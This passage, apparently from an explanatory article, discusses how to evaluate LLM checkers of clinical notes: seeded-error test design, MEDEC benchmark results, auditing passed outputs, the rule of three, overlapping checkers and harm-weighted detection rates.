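Correcting both systems with the same average rates makes the comparison worse, because the formula widens a gap that was already false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to justify using one set of rates for different models. It also asks them to state whether a score is raw or corrected, how many items they used to measure the judge's rates, and what kinds of uncertainty their interval includes. It warns that even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong system ahead when two are nearly tied.

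An impossible result is a useful warning. If Wang et al.'s system passed 97% of the codes at another hospital, the formula would imply that 102% of them were correct. Chance could explain a small excess, but with many codes it is more likely that the system behaves differently on that hospital's records.

### Designing a seeded-error test

When researchers seed outputs with errors, they know where every error is, so they can easily measure the checker's detection rate. It is harder to make the seeded errors resemble those that matter in practice.

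The best source of error types is a set of real failures, such as the findings of earlier audits. A hospital whose coders often record old strokes as new ones should plant that mistake in enough records to measure how often the checker catches it. If a checker finds 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 49% to 94%. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

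Next, someone has to compare the starting outputs with the source record to confirm that they are correct. Otherwise, when a checker finds a real error in an "unaltered" output, it will be counted as a false alarm. The researchers then change one thing at a time. In this example, the source is a clinician's note about a patient with left knee pain and a stroke in 2019, and the output is a summary of that note.

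| Version | Text of the summary | Should the checker flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Left knee pain. Stroke in 2019, no deficit. | No |
| Wrong time | Left knee pain. Acute stroke, no deficit. | Yes |
| Wrong side | Right knee pain. Stroke in 2019, no deficit. | Yes |
| Omission | Left knee pain. | Yes, if the history matters to the patient's care |
| Harmless rewrite | Pain in the left knee. Had a stroke in 2019 and has no remaining deficit. | No |

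Every altered version should still pass the form and terminology checks. If an edit also breaks the JSON or introduces a code that doesn't exist, the checker can flag the output without detecting the wrong content. Running the ordinary validators on the test set and discarding any version that fails prevents this.

The harmless rewrites show whether a checker reacts to errors or merely to edits. They should change about as many words as the seeded errors do, which was not the case in Li and colleagues' radiology pairs. They should also vary in format, because graders can reject correct answers over format alone. In preliminary runs of *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical tests for language models, correct answers to multiple-choice questions got no credit if the model had ignored the requested format (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026). Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where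 the question called for a short answer. The team rewrote its grading program to accept the letter, the text of the answer or both.

Experts who don't know which version is which should compare the edited outputs with the source to confirm that each seeded error is really wrong, that it matters, and that the rewrites changed nothing important. *CTest-Metric* skipped this step. In Corbière and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists considered most of the invented findings insignificant. The test should also exclude any items used to tune the checker's instructions.

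### MEDEC, a public set of seeded errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a ready-made test set of 3,848 clinical texts, each with one error or none. The errors concern the diagnosis, the next step in management, the treatment, the drug, or the organism that caused an infection.

Most of the texts come from medical board exam questions. Annotators put either the right answer or a wrong one into the case description. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems in Seattle. Medical students altered half of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one, and each replacement had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

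The test set has 450 correct notes and 475 with an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 70.2% of them correctly and o1-preview 67.5%. Two doctors reviewed 569 of the notes and correctly classified 79.6% and 71.6% of those they read.

The two models have similar accuracy, but they would be very different to work with. One can calculate the overall rates from the detection rates that Ben Abacha and colleagues report for each type of error.

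| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags in 10,000 notes, 500 of them wrong | Share of those flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 22% | About 2,400 | 13% |
| o1-preview | 95% | 62% | About 6,300 | 7% |

The last two columns apply the rates to a hypothetical hospital where 5% of notes contain an error. A doctor there who used o1-preview as a checker would still have to reread most of the notes.

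Scores have improved since, though not dramatically in the systems tested. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model check each note separately and a third decide when they disagreed. This raised accuracy on MEDEC from 69.6% to 77.0% with Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro and from 53.9% to 69.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the system found more errors or raised fewer false alarms. Both models are also well behind the best now available, so these results don't show how well the best models could do.

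Matched pairs give a stricter test than accuracy. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) pairs notes that contain an error with correct notes about the same case, using MEDEC's exam-based notes and three other test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. The model sees one note at a time, and the researchers pair its answers afterwards. If it flags both notes in a pair, it evidently hasn't distinguished the error from the rest of the case. A checker with o1-preview's rates on MEDEC could get at most 38% of pairs right, because it passes only 38% of the correct notes.

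The number of pairs can overstate the amount of evidence. In the Japanese set, 190 notes with errors are paired with 105 correct ones, so a single false alarm on a correct note can spoil several pairs.

### Are seeded errors easier to find than natural ones?

The errors inserted into MEDEC's hospital notes are probably easier to detect than natural ones, because each must contradict two other parts of the note. A careful reader can therefore find them without the patient's chart, but would need the chart to find a natural error that is repeated consistently throughout a note. MEDEC also gives the checker no source record, so its scores don't measure how well a checker would compare a note with a consultation.

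Seeded errors can also follow a pattern. In MEDEC's exam-based notes, the error is always a wrong answer to the exam question, and *MedGuards* tells its model that errors tend to be in sentences that state a conclusion. This advice helps on the test but may be useless on notes where the error is a wrong allergy or an examination that nobody performed. *MedErrBench* (2026), a newer set of seeded errors, criticises MEDEC for covering too few types of error and only one language. *MEDIC* (2024) lists MEDEC's limit of one error per note as a weakness.

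Models may also have seen the public exam questions in training. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest this as a reason o1-preview was right on 73% of the exam-based notes but only 58% of the private hospital notes. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes (75% against 68%), so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

Some seeded errors may be harder to catch than natural ones. A seeded error taken from an exam question is a wrong answer meant to tempt a medical student, while an AI scribe may record a physical examination in its note on a phone call. Seeded-error tests are therefore good for comparing checkers on known types of error, but the detection rate for natural errors has to come from an audit.

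### Auditing what the checker passed

Hospitals tend to review only the flagged outputs. This shows how many flags are right, but nothing about the errors the checker missed, because those are all among the outputs that passed.

Suppose a checker flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 350 of the 500 are wrong. They then review a random 300 of the 9,500 that passed and find errors in 6, or 2%. That implies the checker missed about 190 errors, so it caught 350 of about 540 wrong outputs, a detection rate of about 65%. It also flagged 150 of about 9,460 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of 1.6%.

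The reviewers read every flagged output but only one in 32 of the others, so each missed error in the sample stands for about 32. The 6 missed errors they found therefore suggest about 192 in total, which means the checker caught roughly 65% of errors (350 of 542). Counting only the errors the reviewers saw would give 350 of 356, or 98%, which is too high. Even the 65% is uncertain, because with 6 errors in 300 sampled outputs, the true share of unflagged outputs with errors could plausibly be anywhere between 0.9% and 4.3%. That puts the detection rate between 46% and 80%.

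Reviewing only flagged outputs can make a worse checker look better. If the developers make the same checker less sensitive, it might flag 100 outputs, of which 90 are wrong. The share of correct flags then rises from 70% to 90%, while reviewers find 90 errors instead of 350. A manager who sees only those figures could conclude that both the checker and the records have improved, even though the checker now misses 260 more errors.

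Auditors should receive flagged and passed outputs in random order without the checker's verdicts, since a flag would influence their judgement. They also need the source record. The cleaned answer key of Abu Dayeh and colleagues still needs such an audit. Experts could review random samples of the codes DeepSeek-V3 kept and the codes it deleted, which would show how often it kept incorrect codes and deleted correct ones.

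### When the audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share p of the passed outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

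| Passed outputs reviewed, no errors found | Upper 95% limit for the error rate | Errors that could remain in 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 95 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

In the example above, a clean sample of 300 would therefore have been compatible with 95 missed errors and a detection rate of 79%.

The rule assumes that the reviewer would notice every error. Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found only about half of the omissions they were looking for. If reviewers miss half of the omissions, the upper limit on the omission rate is about 6/n, so the rate could be as high as 2% even if they found none in 300 outputs.

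The limit also applies only to the whole group that was sampled. If just 10 of the 300 outputs contain a stroke code, the audit can't rule out that a quarter of the stroke codes are wrong. A hospital that worries about stroke codes should draw a separate sample of them.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each find 80 of 100 errors and raise a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs.

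| Errors that both checkers miss | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| 4, if their misses are unrelated | 96 |
| 15 | 85 |
| 20, if they miss exactly the same ones | 80 |

If the two checkers' false alarms are unrelated, the pair flags almost 10% of the correct outputs, about twice as many as one checker alone. In the middle row, the hospital catches 5 more errors in exchange for these extra false alarms.

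Checkers are likely to miss some of the same errors, as Ghafouri's six judges did, because some errors are hard for every checker to catch. Even two checkers with nothing in common will both do badly on an error that can only be caught with a document neither of them has. *MedGuards* is vulnerable to the same problem because its third model decides only when the first two disagree, so a wrong note gets through if they both pass it.

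Adding a weak checker that uses different information can catch more errors than adding a second strong one. Suppose that 80 of 100 errors are false statements and 20 are omissions. An evidence-linked check that catches 95% of false statements and no omissions finds 76 errors. A second such check can raise the total to at most 80. Adding instead a search for omissions that finds only a quarter of them, about what the most precise version from Fox and colleagues achieved, raises the total to 81.

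The overlap between two checkers' findings gives a reliable estimate of how many errors both missed only if their misses are unrelated. The method is the one biologists use to estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many they catch again. In the middle row of the table, checker A finds 80 errors, checker B finds 80, and 75 are the same, so the method estimates 80 × 80 / 75, or about 85 errors in all. The two checkers have found 85 between them, which suggests that almost none are missing, but 15 remain. Only seeded errors or an audit of the outputs that both checkers passed would reveal them.

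### Weighting errors by harm

In a detection rate, a misspelt street name counts as much as a tenfold overdose. If a test contains 90 minor errors and 10 dangerous ones, a checker that catches all the minor errors and none of the dangerous ones has a detection rate of 90%.

| | Minor errors found | Dangerous errors found | Detection rate | Detection rate if a dangerous error counts as 20 minor ones |
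|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 85 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 87% | 43% |
| Checker B | 45 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 54% | 78% |

Nobody can prove that 20 is the right weight, but choosing between the two checkers doesn't require an exact number. Checker B misses 40 more minor errors than the other checker but 7 fewer dangerous ones. It is therefore better if one dangerous error matters more than about six minor ones, and few hospitals would give an overdose less weight than that.

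Researchers should fix the weights before they see the results, so that they can't choose weights that favour their own system. They should also publish the counts for each type of error, so that a hospital with different priorities can apply its own weights. Detection rates based on small counts also need careful interpretation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest detection rate on MEDEC, 83%, was for wrong organisms, but the model found 15 of only 18 such errors in the test set.
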